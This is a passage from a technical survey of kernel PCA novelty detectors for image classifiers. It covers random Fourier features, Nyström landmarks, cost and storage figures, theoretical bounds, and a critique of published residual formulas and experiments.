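A full eigendecomposition of the matrix takes about N³ operations, or 2 × 10¹⁸. Sterge and Sriperumbudur (2021) estimate in *Statistical Optimality and Computational Efficiency of Nyström Kernel PCA* that finding only the q leading eigenvectors with the iterative Lanczos method takes about N²q operations. For 1,000 components that is 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, which is feasible for a single run on a large computer.

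Scoring is a more lasting problem because each projection f_l(z) contains a kernel value for every training vector. The detector therefore has to store all 1.28 million feature vectors and compare every new image with all of them. With a ResNet50's 2,048 features, these comparisons take 2.6 billion multiplications per image before any projection is computed.

Smaller datasets are much easier to handle because the kernel matrix grows with the square of N. In 2024, Fang and colleagues ran exact kernel PCA on CIFAR-10 using 5,000 training images, whose kernel matrix takes only 100 megabytes.

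Kernel PCA has been applied to ImageNet-1K by replacing the kernel's implicit feature map φ with an explicit map Φ, which turns each feature vector into M numbers so that Φ(x)·Φ(y) is close to the kernel value k(x, y). Ordinary PCA on these M numbers then approximates kernel PCA. With M = 4,096, the covariance matrix takes 67 megabytes, about 1/100,000 of the memory needed for the kernel matrix.

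### Random Fourier features

Rahimi and Recht introduced random Fourier features in 2007. The method relies on Bochner's theorem, which concerns continuous functions of the difference x − y. Such a function is a kernel if and only if it is the Fourier transform of a finite non-negative measure. If k(x, x) = 1, the measure is a probability distribution, and the theorem gives

k(x, y) = E[cos(ω·(x − y))]

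where E is the average over random vectors ω from that distribution.

For the Gaussian kernel, the coordinates of ω are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 2γ. The product ω·(x − y) is then normal with mean 0 and variance 2γ‖x − y‖². The average cosine of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance s² is exp(−s²/2), so the average of cos(ω·(x − y)) is exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which is the Gaussian kernel. A larger γ makes the cosines oscillate faster, so similarity falls off at shorter distances. The same method works for the Laplacian kernel if the coordinates of ω come from a Cauchy distribution.

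Both papers by Fang and colleagues give the Gaussian distribution as N(0, √(2γ) I). The second entry is conventionally the covariance, but √(2γ) is the standard deviation. A reader who used it as the variance would get a Gaussian kernel with width parameter √(γ/2) instead of γ, and the two are equal only at γ = 0.5.

The average above is not yet an inner product, because x and y appear inside the same cosine. A random shift u, uniform between 0 and 2π, separates them:

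2 cos(ω·x + u) cos(ω·y + u) = cos(ω·(x − y)) + cos(ω·(x + y) + 2u)

The last term averages to zero over u. With M independent draws of ω and u, the map is therefore

Φ(x) = √(2/M) [cos(ω₁·x + u₁), …, cos(ω_M·x + u_M)]

and the average of Φ(x)·Φ(y) over the draws is exactly k(x, y).

As a check, take x = (1, 0), y = (0, 1) and γ = 0.5. The squared distance is 2, so the true kernel value is exp(−1) = 0.368. The coordinates of ω have variance 1. Suppose that four draws come out like this:

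| ω | u | cos(ω·x + u) | cos(ω·y + u) | Twice the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.3) | 1.0 | 0.071 | 0.765 | 0.108 |
| (−1.2, 0.4) | 4.0 | −0.942 | −0.307 | 0.579 |
| (0.8, 1.1) | 2.5 | −0.987 | −0.897 | 1.771 |
| (−0.2, −0.9) | 5.5 | 0.554 | −0.112 | −0.124 |

The average of the last column is 0.58, well above 0.368, but four draws are very few. The variance of a single entry in that column is ½[1 + (1 − k²)²], where k is the true kernel value. The typical error of the average over M draws is therefore between 0.71/√M and 1/√M, so halving it takes four times as many features. For this pair, the typical error is 0.47 with four draws and 0.015 with 4,096.

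*Approximate Kernel PCA Using Random Features* (Sriperumbudur and Sterge, 2017) describes a version without shifts, in which each ω supplies both a cosine and a sine. With M numbers in total, its typical error is (1 − k²)/√M, which is never larger than the shifted version's and is much smaller for similar inputs. At k = 0.8 and M = 4,096, for example, it is 0.006 instead of 0.012. Every mapped vector also has length exactly one, as in the true feature space. This seems useful for a residual, which depends on the mapped vector's distance from the mean. Fang and colleagues use the shifted version and do not compare the two.

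### From random draws to a residual

The complete detector works as follows:

1. Draw M vectors ω and M shifts u, and store them.
2. Divide each training feature vector by its length and map it with Φ.
3. Run ordinary PCA on the mapped vectors. A program can compute their M-by-M covariance matrix in batches by keeping running sums, so it never has to hold all the mapped vectors in memory.
4. Scale and map a new image's feature vector in the same way, and compute its residual from the fitted subspace.

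Step 4 has to use the same draws as step 2, because the mean and the eigenvectors refer to those particular cosines.

In 2024, Fang and colleagues set M to twice the number of original features on ImageNet-1K, which gives 4,096 for ResNet50 and 2,560 for MobileNet. On CIFAR-10, they set M to four times ResNet18's 512 features.

The approximation maps inputs into a space with only M dimensions. More than a million training vectors will normally span that space, so no part of a new input's image lies outside their span. The squared residual then equals the sum of the squared projections onto the M − q discarded components. The kernel formula that Fang and colleagues published relies on this identity, which holds in the mapped space but not in the exact feature space.

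### The Nyström map

The Nyström method, which Williams and Seeger applied to kernels in 2001, starts from M training vectors called landmarks. It replaces the image φ(z) of each input z with the closest point in the span of the landmarks' images.

Let K_L be the M-by-M kernel matrix of the landmarks, and let k_z be the list of kernel values between z and each landmark. The closest point is a weighted sum of the landmarks' images, with a list of weights c. What remains of φ(z) has to be perpendicular to every landmark's image, so K_L c = k_z and therefore c = K_L⁻¹ k_z. The inner product of two such points is

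k̂(x, y) = k_xᵀ K_L⁻¹ k_y

To get an explicit map, write K_L as VΛVᵀ, with its eigenvectors in the columns of V and its eigenvalues on the diagonal of Λ. Then

Φ(z) = Λ^(−1/2) Vᵀ k_z

has exactly these inner products. If two landmarks are nearly identical, one eigenvalue is close to zero, and dividing by its square root magnifies rounding errors. Programs can avoid this by leaving out the smallest eigenvalues. After the mapping, the detector continues with steps 3 and 4 above.

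The accuracy of the approximation depends on where the landmarks are. If x is itself a landmark, k̂(x, y) is exactly k(x, y) for every y. With a single landmark l, the approximation is k(x, l) k(l, y). For the earlier pair, (1, 0) and (0, 1), a landmark at (1, 0) gives the correct value of 0.368. A landmark halfway between them on the circle gives 0.56, and one at (−1, 0) gives 0.05.

Landmarks adapt to the data because they lie where the training vectors lie. Random Fourier features come from a distribution that depends only on γ, so they cover all directions in feature space equally, including those in which familiar features hardly vary. If the training vectors formed 50 tight clusters, one landmark in each would reproduce almost the whole kernel matrix, while 50 random features would still have typical errors of 0.10 to 0.14 for most pairs.

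### What the Nyström residual leaves out

The Nyström map drops the part of φ(z) perpendicular to the span of the landmarks. The squared length of this part is 1 − ‖Φ(z)‖², and in exact kernel PCA it counts towards the residual. An input far from every landmark has kernel values close to 0, so the map sends it close to the zero vector.

The four-point circle shows the effect. Suppose that γ = 0.5 and all four training vectors are landmarks, so that the approximation reproduces their kernel matrix exactly. The squared residuals are:

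| Vector | Exact, two components | Nyström, two components | Nyström, three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), a training point | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| (0.71, 0.71), unseen, on the circle | 0.17 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |
| (0, 0), the centre | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| very far away | 1.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

With two components, the Nyström residual wrongly ranks the centre as more familiar than the training points. With three, which explain all the training variance, the order is right again. The residual of the unseen vector on the circle is then much closer to those of the training points than to that of the centre, and the separation is better than with exact kernel PCA in this example. So the omission can help or hurt, depending on how many components the detector keeps. This may partly explain why the Nyström detector of Fang and colleagues needs more than 99% of the variance, although real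 features could behave quite differently from four points.

Adding 1 − ‖Φ(z)‖² to the squared residual would restore the missing part with almost no extra computation, since the detector has already computed Φ(z). The published algorithm does not do this. Random Fourier features do not need this correction, because they approximate every kernel value, whether or not the input is near a training point. With enough features, the residuals approach the values in the exact column.

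### Counting the operations

Fang and colleagues label the time and memory for scoring as O(1) for the cosine residual and O(M) for both Gaussian approximations, compared with O(N) for a nearest-neighbour search. These labels describe how the cost of the map grows with M or N, but they count the product of two m-dimensional vectors as a single step. They also leave out the projection onto the q components. The main multiplication counts are:

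| Detector | Fitting | Scoring one image |
|---|---|---|
| Exact kernel PCA | N²m + N²q | Nm + Nq |
| Nearest neighbour | none | Nm |
| Cosine residual | Nm² + m³ | mq |
| Random Fourier features | NMm + NM² + M³ | Mm + Mq |
| Nyström | NMm + 2NM² + M³ | Mm + M² + Mq |

The scoring entries in the table are for a detector that uses Pythagoras' theorem to calculate the residual from the projections. The published formula also maps the projection back into the full space, which doubles the last term in each of the bottom three rows.

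On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet50, fitting takes about 3 × 10¹³ multiplications for 4,096 random features and half as many for 2,048 landmarks. Exact kernel PCA with 1,000 components would take about 5 × 10¹⁵.

At these sizes, applying either map to an image during scoring takes 8.4 million multiplications, about 300 times fewer than comparing the image with every training vector. The random-feature map uses one product with a 4,096-by-2,048 matrix. The Nyström map uses two products with 2,048-by-2,048 matrices, one for the similarities to the landmarks and one for Λ^(−1/2)Vᵀ.

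A ResNet50 needs about 4 billion multiplications to compute the features for one image. Either approximation adds less than 1% to that, while a full nearest-neighbour search adds about 65%.

### Measured time and storage

Fang and colleagues measured the cost of scoring one image in 2024, and Fang and colleagues published new measurements in the 2025 paper. Both sets are for a ResNet50 on ImageNet-1K, on the same model of graphics processor, and exclude the time the network takes to compute the features:

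| Detector | Time, 2024 | Storage, 2024 | Time, 2025 | Storage, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 15.59 ms | 20 GiB | 15.59 ms | 20 GiB |
| Cosine residual | 0.035 ms | 22 MiB | not given | not given |
| Random Fourier features, M = 4,096 | 0.086 ms | 29 MiB | 0.464 ms | 93 MiB |
| Nyström, M = 2,048 | not given | not given | 0.212 ms | 83 MiB |

By these figures, the approximations are 34 to 181 times faster than the nearest-neighbour search and need at most 1/200 of the storage. The figures for random Fourier features differ a lot between the two papers, and neither paper explains why.

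The two storage figures for random features, 29 and 93 MiB, probably differ because in 2024 Fang and colleagues counted only the projection matrix U and the mean. A working detector also has to store the random vectors ω, which form a 4,096-by-2,048 matrix. At 8 bytes per number, this matrix takes 64 MiB, exactly the difference between the two figures. The nearest-neighbour figure also fits 8-byte numbers, since 1,281,167 vectors of 2,048 such numbers take 19.5 GiB. The 93 MiB figure is therefore probably the complete one, and single precision would halve it.

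The storage figures also give a rough estimate of q, which neither paper reports for these experiments. If each number takes 8 bytes, 29 MiB can hold about 930 components of length 4,096. For the Nyström detector, the landmarks and the matrix V take 32 MiB each, leaving 19 MiB for about 1,200 components of length 2,048.

The difference in time is harder to explain. The 2024 timing may have left out the cosine map, as the storage figure left out ω, but including the map would only roughly double the number of multiplications, and the measured time rose more than fivefold. The later program may instead have drawn new random vectors for each image. In the 2025 paper, Fang and colleagues list the sampling of ω and u among the operations needed to map a new input. Drawing 8.4 million random numbers per image would take noticeable time, and a working detector would draw them only once. Confirming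 either explanation would require the timing code.

The same uncertainty affects the comparison between the two approximations. The Nyström detector was more than twice as fast in 2025, but with the estimated values of q it needs only about 16% fewer multiplications, so most of its speed advantage may come from the implementation.

### How many features or landmarks are enough in theory

Statisticians have studied how large M must be for approximate kernel PCA to reconstruct familiar data as well as exact kernel PCA. If we knew the whole distribution of familiar inputs, the best subspace with q components would leave an average squared residual of

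λ_{q+1} + λ_{q+2} + …

the sum of the discarded variances. Exact kernel PCA sees only N examples, so its subspace is somewhat worse. The theorems let q grow with N and compare how fast the errors shrink. An approximation keeps the statistical accuracy if its error shrinks at the same rate as that of exact kernel PCA.

The answers depend on how quickly the variances λᵢ decrease. λᵢ is proportional to i^(−α) for some α > 1 under polynomial decay, and to e^(−ci) for some c > 0 under exponential decay. The theorems also assume that the kernel is bounded, as the Gaussian is, and that no two variances are equal.

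**Random features.** Random features and the exact kernel have different feature spaces, so their residuals can't be compared directly. Sriperumbudur and Sterge instead treat the mapped inputs and their reconstructions as functions and average the squared differences over the data distribution. Under this measure, they found that N^(2/3) random features are enough for polynomial decay and about √N for exponential decay. For ImageNet-1K, that is about 11,800 and 1,130 features, ignoring constant factors. Fang and colleagues used 4,096, which is between the two. An earlier bound by Lopez-Paz and colleagues was too loose to be useful because it required more features than training examples. In 2018, Ullah and colleagues also arrived at roughly √N features for a streaming version of kernel PCA.

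Sriperumbudur and Sterge also analyzed how closely the approximate subspace matches the ideal one, which is a stricter test than reconstruction error. On this test, √N features is the threshold below which random-feature kernel PCA converges more slowly than exact kernel PCA.

These results apply to far fewer components than the detectors use. If the variances decay polynomially, the theorem on reconstruction error requires the number of components q to grow more slowly than N^(1/(2α)). For α = 2 and the size of ImageNet-1K, this limit is about 34 components, and the best rate comes at about 7. A detector with 930 components would be within the range only if α were below about 1.03, meaning that the variances decrease almost as slowly as the assumption allows.

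Sterge, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2019), in *Gain with no Pain*, gave the first proof that Nyström sampling can reduce the computation kernel PCA needs with no loss of statistical accuracy. Their analysis assumed that the mapped data have mean zero, which is never true of the Gaussian kernel because all its values are positive, so the mapped vectors point in broadly the same direction. Sterge and Sriperumbudur removed the assumption in 2021 by analysing centred kernel PCA. Their main error measure, the average squared residual in the kernel's feature space, is also the relevant one for a detector.

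For polynomial decay and q = N^(θ/α) components, with θ below 1, a number of landmarks proportional to N^θ log N, or equivalently q^α log N, is provably enough. With α = 2 and a proportionality constant of 1, keeping 10 components on ImageNet-1K takes about 1,400 landmarks, and keeping 100 takes about 140,000. For a given q, faster decay requires more landmarks because exact kernel PCA leaves a smaller error for the approximation to match. The method requires less computation than the Lanczos method only if θ is below α/(2α − 1), which corresponds to up to about 100 components in this example.

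Sterge and Sriperumbudur also compared the two approximations, using the function-based measure that works for both. The error bound for random features contains a term proportional to 1/M, however fast the variances decrease. This is consistent with the error of about 1/√M in each kernel value. The Nyström bound has no such term, and they conclude that Nyström is the better approximation. Because they compared upper bounds, the result does not prove that Nyström is more accurate on every dataset, but it is consistent with the idea that landmarks adapt to the data.

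For the Gaussian kernel, the average squared residual can never exceed 1, even with no components, so an error bound above 1 is useless. With the constants in the 2021 theorem and a confidence of 89%, the Nyström bound can fall below 1 only with at least about 38,000 landmarks. The theorem therefore gives no useful numerical guarantee for 2,048 landmarks. It does show how the required number grows, and a real approximation may be far more accurate than the bound.

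The Nyström theorem also assumes that the landmarks are a uniform random sample of the training data, but Fang and colleagues use the images on which the classifier is least confident. All of these guarantees apply only to averages over familiar inputs, while FPR95 depends on the familiar inputs with the largest residuals and on the residuals of novel inputs. An approximation could therefore meet every guarantee and still detect novel inputs better or worse than exact kernel PCA.

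## Whether a closer approximation detects better

An approximation to kernel PCA can be designed to reproduce the residuals of exact kernel PCA or to tell familiar inputs from novel ones. In their 2025 paper, Fang and colleagues write that the accuracy of the Nyström map is "no longer the main concern" and pick its landmarks to improve detection.

### Three ways to choose landmarks

Fang and colleagues rank the training images by log-sum-exp, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, and use the 2,048 images with the smallest values. These low-confidence landmarks make up 0.16% of ImageNet-1K. (The paper calls them low-energy, but the usual energy score has the opposite sign.) For comparison, they also tried a uniform random sample and the images with the largest values. The results for a ResNet50 are:

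| Landmarks | iNaturalist, FPR95 | SUN, FPR95 | Places, FPR95 | Textures, FPR95 | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 52.28% | 61.50% | 73.59% | 12.38% | 49.94% | 87.17% |
| High-confidence | 67.04% | 75.47% | 82.43% | 7.98% | 58.23% | 83.79% |
| Low-confidence | 38.61% | 43.47% | 57.35% | 13.16% | 38.15% | 91.02% |

Random Fourier features average 48.60% and 87.53%, about the same as uniform landmarks. So the Nyström method's ten-point lead over random features comes from using the classifier's confidence to choose the landmarks. Landmarks sampled uniformly from the data only match random features, though they do so with half as many mapped dimensions.

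The high-confidence row nearly matches the cosine residual, with FPR95 within 0.4 points on every test set. A very wide Gaussian kernel would produce the same match. Fang and colleagues do not say whether they tuned γ separately for each set of landmarks. If they did, the table compares kernel widths as well as landmarks.

In 2024, Fang and colleagues used the classifier's confidence more directly, multiplying the log-sum-exp of each test image's logits by one minus the image's random-feature residual. This gave an average FPR95 of 32.65%, better than low-confidence landmarks and log-sum-exp alone (58.41%). However, the landmark method doesn't need the test image's logits.

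### The argument for low-confidence landmarks

Fang and colleagues explain the improvement in four steps:

1. A low log-sum-exp means that the logits are spread out, with no dominant class.
2. Training images like this lie near the boundary between familiar and novel inputs.
3. Landmarks near the boundary make the principal components follow variation relative to it, much as support vectors fix the boundary of a support vector machine.
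4. The residual therefore reacts more strongly to novel inputs.

The first step is not generally true, because log-sum-exp measures the size of the logits more than their spread. Logits of 5, 0 and 0 have a log-sum-exp of 5.0 and a top probability of 98.7%. Logits of 10, 10 and 10 have a higher log-sum-exp, 11.1, but a top probability of only 33.3%. Log-sum-exp also tends to rise with the length of the feature vector, so the rule probably also selects images with short vectors, and the later scaling removes that difference in length.

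The second step is more plausible. Log-sum-exp alone separates familiar from novel images with an average AUROC of 86.17%, so low values are more typical of novel images. But an image can also be hard to classify because it lies near the boundary between two known classes, which is different from the boundary between familiar and novel images.

Some landmarks may be novel images with a familiar label. Rozumnyi and colleagues found 655 such images in the ImageNet-1K validation set, or 1.3% of its 50,000 images. At the same rate, the training set would contain about 16,800, eight times the number of landmarks. But the network trained on those images, so it may have learned to label them confidently.

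The third step does not match the algorithm, which fits PCA to all the mapped training images, so the components still maximise variance over the whole training set. The landmarks only determine which part of each image's position in the kernel's feature space the detector can use. The comparison with support vectors is also misleading, because similarity to the support vectors in a one-class support vector machine makes an input more acceptable, whereas similarity to the landmarks here can make it look more novel.

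### How poor landmarks can help

An artificial example with five features and γ = 1 shows how this can happen. Half the training vectors are (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and half are (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), which represent two classes. There are also a few atypical training vectors at (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), too few to affect the mean or the components noticeably. The detector keeps one component, the difference between the classes. It uses either the two typical vectors or the two atypical ones as landmarks. The squared residuals are:

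| Input | Feature vector | Exact | Typical landmarks | Atypical landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, with a harmless variation | (0.8, 0, 0, 0, 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.048 | 0.003 |
| Familiar but atypical | (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0, 0) | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Novel, similar to the atypical images | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 1.30 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Novel, similar to no training image | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 1.30 | 0.33 | 0.033 |

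The atypical landmarks approximate the kernel very badly. They give a typical training vector a similarity to itself of 0.21 instead of 1. Yet they best separate the first novel input from the harmless variation. The squared residuals of the two differ by a factor of 62, compared with 7 for typical landmarks and 2 for exact kernel PCA. The harmless variation hardly changes an image's similarity to distant landmarks, so it has little effect on the detector.

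This has two drawbacks. First, the familiar but atypical image now looks more novel than either novel input, although a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images can still work if such images are rare. Second, the detector becomes much more sensitive to novel inputs that resemble the landmarks than to others, whereas exact kernel PCA treats the two novel inputs alike.

Results on real images show a similar specialisation. Fang and colleagues tested random features and low-confidence landmarks on three ImageNet-1K networks, including a ResNet50 trained with a contrastive loss and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The table gives FPR95 for Textures and the average for the other three test sets:

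| Network | Other sets, random features | Other sets, low-confidence landmarks | Textures, random features | Textures, low-confidence landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, standard | 61.8% | 46.5% | 9.0% | 13.2% |
| ResNet50, contrastive | 39.4% | 18.6% | 10.2% | 24.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.9% | 38.2% | 49.4% | 53.2% |

In every network, low-confidence landmarks improve detection of plants and scenes by 14 to 21 points but worsen detection of textures. One possible reason is that many low-confidence ImageNet photographs show cluttered scenes, which look more like the images in SUN and Places than like close-up surface patterns. Looking at the 2,048 landmarks would be an easy way to check this.

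The contrastive ResNet50 with low-confidence landmarks accepts only 29.8% of Places, although Bitterwolf and colleagues estimate that 59.5% of the dataset's images have familiar content. It must therefore reject at least about half of those familiar images. The detector seems to react to scenes whether or not they contain a known object, so some of the measured improvement on scenes may be of little use to someone who wants those objects recognised.

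On CIFAR-10, the advantage over random features almost disappears. With standard training, average FPR95 is 25.73% for the Nyström detector and 27.34% for random features; with contrastive training, the figures are 7.64% and 7.35%. Fang and colleagues think the two approximations are about equally accurate on such small datasets. Another possible explanation is that the network classifies nearly all of its 50,000 training images confidently, leaving few atypical ones to use as landmarks.

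### More features and more landmarks

Both papers vary the size of the approximation while holding γ and the explained variance fixed. Detection improves with more random features on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K, and with more low-confidence landmarks on ImageNet-1K. In the 2025 paper, 1,024 low-confidence landmarks give better detection than 4,096 random features.

For random features, the improvement is reasonable evidence that a closer approximation helps, because the random error in each kernel value can hide small differences between residuals. But the number of components needed for a fixed explained variance can also change, so approximation accuracy may not be the only cause.

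The evidence is weaker for landmarks because adding more also changes what kind of images are used as landmarks. The 2,048 lowest-confidence images have a higher average confidence than the 1,024 lowest. If every training image were a landmark, uniform and low-confidence selection would give the same detector for the same γ and number of components. At 2,048 landmarks their FPR95 differs by 12 points, so as the number grew, either uniform landmarks would improve a lot or low-confidence landmarks would eventually get worse. In the second case, the closest approximation would not give the best detector. A run with many more landmarks could show which is true.

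### The comparison with exact kernel PCA

In 2024, Fang and colleagues compared their explicit maps with kernel PCA computed from the kernel matrix, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and random samples of 1,000 test images. They plotted the kernel-matrix version's average FPR95 over a range of explained variances, next to the explicit map's best result. The kernel-matrix version did worse with both the cosine and the cosine-Gaussian kernel. They concluded that explicit maps are more effective and need less computation.

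The result for the cosine kernel is suspicious. The kernel's explicit map is exact, so PCA on the covariance matrix and PCA on the kernel matrix are equivalent. Apart from rounding, their residuals can differ only if the training images, the number of components or the formula differ.

The formula printed in the paper is

e(z) = ‖Aᵀ k_z‖

where k_z is the list of kernel values between z and the training vectors, and the columns of A are the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix with the smallest eigenvalues. The correct formula subtracts the squared projections onto the kept components from the squared distance to the mean. The printed version differs from it in three ways:

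- **Scaling.** It doesn't divide each projection by the square root of its eigenvalue. Each squared projection is therefore multiplied by the eigenvalue, and the directions in which familiar data vary least count least. A projection of a given size counts 100 times as much for an eigenvalue of 0.1 as for one of 0.001.
- **The part outside the training span.** It leaves this out completely.
- **Centring.** It uses the kernel values without centring them, so the mean takes up part of the explained variance.

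On the four-point circle with γ = 0.5, the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue is (1, −1, 1, −1)/2. Using it alone as A leaves out the same discarded direction as before, so the results are comparable with the earlier residuals for two centred components (not squared here):

| Vector | Printed formula | With the scaling restored | Correct residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), a training point | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
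| (0.71, 0.71), unseen, on the circle | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| (0, 0), the centre | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| very far away | 0 | 0 | 1.21 |

The printed formula ranks the training points as the most novel. Restoring the scaling corrects the value for the training point but leaves the other three at zero, because their residuals have no component along the discarded direction. Centring does not change the first two columns in this example.

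The mistake arises in going from an explicit map to a kernel matrix. Fang and colleagues prove that, for an explicit map, the residual equals the length of the projection onto the discarded components. This equality does not hold in general for a kernel matrix. The 2024 appendix gives no proof of the kernel version, and the 2025 appendix repeats the explicit-map proof and then presents the kernel version as a consequence of it.

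With the cosine kernel, only the scaling and centring errors should matter, because 5,000 images will normally span all 512 features of the ResNet18, leaving no part of a new vector outside the span. With the Gaussian kernel, all three errors should matter.

The program behind the experiment may have used a different formula from the printed one, and only its code would show whether it did. If it followed the printed formula, the experiment compared a sound score with a faulty one and does not measure how well exact kernel PCA detects novel inputs. If it used the correct formula, the worse result with the cosine kernel would still need an explanation. Either way, the experiment does not establish that approximating the kernel improves detection.

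A fair comparison would fit both versions to the same 5,000 images with the same γ, use the centred formula, and choose the number of components without looking at the novel test sets. It would also repeat the test on several random subsets. The two versions should agree almost exactly with the cosine kernel, so including it would be a useful check. With 1,000 novel images and an FPR95 near 30%, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 1.4 points on each test set, and the threshold adds more. The same experiment could use 20 images from each ImageNet-1K class, and the kernel matrix would then take 1.6 gigabytes in single precision.

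### Do exact and approximate residuals agree?

The 2025 paper plots exact residuals against those of both approximations, for familiar and novel data. Fang and colleagues report only a marginal gap and say the Nyström residuals converge better than those from random features. They refer to the same faulty formula for the exact values.

If the printed formula was used, close agreement would be strange. As the number of random features grows, their residual approaches the correct one, including the part outside the training span. The Nyström residual leaves out the part outside the landmarks' span but scales its projections correctly. At the centre of the four-point circle, the random-feature residual would approach 0.50 and the Nyström residual with all four landmarks is 0.20, while the printed formula gives 0. The program may have put approximate kernel values into the same formula, in which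 case the plot would show only the weaker result that the kernel values agree.

The agreement also can't hold in general. On ImageNet-1K, the two approximations differ by more than ten points in average FPR95. If both had residuals very close to the exact ones, their residuals and detection results would be very close to each other. The two detectors may use different values of γ or different numbers of components, in which case they approximate different exact detectors. Otherwise, at least one of them is a poor approximation at the sizes used.

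A small dataset could explain why a plot shows good agreement anyway, since exact kernel PCA is practical mainly on small training sets. With 5,000 training images, 2,048 landmarks would be 41% of the data, compared with 0.16% on ImageNet-1K, and almost any choice of landmarks would approximate the kernel fairly well. A more relevant measure would be the share of each mapped vector's squared length that the landmarks miss, 1 − ‖Φ(z)‖², averaged over familiar ImageNet images. Computing it for uniform, high-confidence and low-confidence landmarks, with the same γ, would show whether the most accurate set also detects best.

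## Other residuals for curved data

Kernel PCA handles curved data by applying a fixed nonlinear map and then fitting one flat subspace. Other detectors learn the map from the training data, replace the single subspace with many small ones, or use class labels to decide which variation to ignore.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns an input z into a list of numbers, the code, and the decoder turns the code back into a reconstruction of z. Training adjusts both networks to make the average squared reconstruction error on familiar inputs small, and the same error is the novelty score:

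e(z)² = ‖z − decoder(encoder(z))‖²

If an autoencoder's encoder and decoder are both linear and its code has q numbers, the best autoencoder reconstructs inputs exactly as PCA with q components does, so its score is the linear residual. With nonlinear networks, the reconstructions can follow a curve. The score is a distance in the original feature space, whereas the kernel residual is a distance in the kernel's feature space. Training a nonlinear autoencoder can stop at a poor local minimum. *A Kernel Autoassociator Approach to Pattern Classification* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2005) cites a face recognition study in which linear PCA could do better than a nonlinear autoencoder, possibly for this reason.

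Fang and colleagues trained a small autoencoder, with two layers each in the encoder and decoder, on the ResNet50 features of ImageNet-1K. It averaged 60.18% FPR95 and 82.79% AUROC over the four standard test sets, far better than the linear residual (84.41% and 57.46%) but slightly worse than the cosine residual (58.40% and 83.86%). They do not say whether they first scaled the features to length one. If they did, the autoencoder was no better than PCA on the same vectors; otherwise, it overcame much of the length problem without scaling.

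They explain the weak result by saying that the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction of familiar features but does not encourage separation from novel ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because PCA and kernel PCA have the same kind of objective.

More specifically, the decoder may also reconstruct novel inputs well. Suppose again that familiar vectors form a circle of radius 1. With a code of one number, the decoder can output only points along a curve. If that curve follows the circle, the centre has an error of about 1. With a code of two numbers, the networks can copy the whole plane, so the centre can have an error of 0, and training on the circle alone doesn't prevent this. Fang and colleagues list a mapped dimension of 2,048 for their autoencoder, the same as the number of features. If this is the length of the code, the networks could in principle copy every input.

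The detector that Zhang and colleagues proposed has a similar problem, even though it uses a fixed kernel and learns only the map back to the original space. In the simplest version, the reconstruction is A k_z, where k_z lists the kernel values between z and the training vectors, and the matrix A minimises the squared error on the training data. On the four-point circle with γ = 0.5, the reconstruction error is 0 at the training vectors, 0.08 at the unseen vector (0.71, 0.71) and 0 at the centre. The centre is equally similar to all four training vectors, so their contributions cancel and the reconstruction is the centre. The kernel residual, with the same kernel and two components, ranks the centre as more novel than any point on the circle.

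### Learning the kernel and the subspace together

Tonin, Patrinos and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection using Stiefel-Restricted Kernel Machine*, combined an autoencoder with a kernel residual. Their encoder φ turns an image x into 50 numbers. A matrix U, whose columns are perpendicular and have length one, defines a 10-dimensional subspace of the encoder's output space, and a decoder ψ reconstructs the image from the projection onto that subspace. The name of the method comes from the Stiefel manifold, which is the set of all matrices with such columns. Training minimises the average of

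‖(I − U Uᵀ)φ(x)‖² + λ‖x − ψ(U Uᵀφ(x))‖²

with λ = 100. The first term is the squared residual of PCA with the kernel k(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y), and the second is the decoder's error. Training therefore chooses the kernel as well as the subspace. Without the second term, the encoder could map every image to zero, which would make every residual zero. The constraint on U ensures that U Uᵀ is a projection, so the first term remains a distance from a subspace.

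Tonin and colleagues trained the model on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, without using class labels. They tried two scores, the residual alone and the full objective. The table compares the FPR95 of both with that of linear PCA on pixels and of a variational autoencoder, which adds noise to the code during training:

| Novel images | Residual alone | Full objective | Variational autoencoder | Linear PCA |
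|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.38% | 75.73% | 2.67% | 99.99% |
| dSprites (simple shapes) | 2.71% | 99.21% | 69.43% | 99.79% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.64% | 1.34% | 27.42% | 75.31% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 13.40% | 0.34% | 6.50% | 65.76% |

On dSprites, the full objective has an AUROC of 11.61%, so in about 88% of pairs the novel shape gets a more normal score than the familiar piece of clothing. The residual alone has an AUROC of 99.17%, so the decoder's error must cause the reversal, presumably because a plain shape on a plain background is easier to reconstruct than a patterned shirt. This is good evidence that a decoder can reconstruct novel inputs too well.

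Tonin and colleagues conclude that the residual suits novel data similar to the training data and the full objective suits data further away. A second experiment makes this rule doubtful. They trained the model on normal heartbeats from electrocardiograms and tested it on abnormal ones, which one would expect to resemble the normal ones fairly closely. The residual alone was no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 50.39%, while the full objective reached 94.02%. Someone with only familiar data would therefore have no reliable way to choose between the two scores.

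### Local flat pieces

A small enough piece of a smooth curved sheet is almost flat, so a detector can approximate the sheet with many small planes and score an input by its distance from a nearby plane. Xuhui Li, Zhen Fang and colleagues (2024) call this score the tangent distance in *Characterizing Submanifold Region for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. It is a linear residual from a local subspace and uses no kernel.

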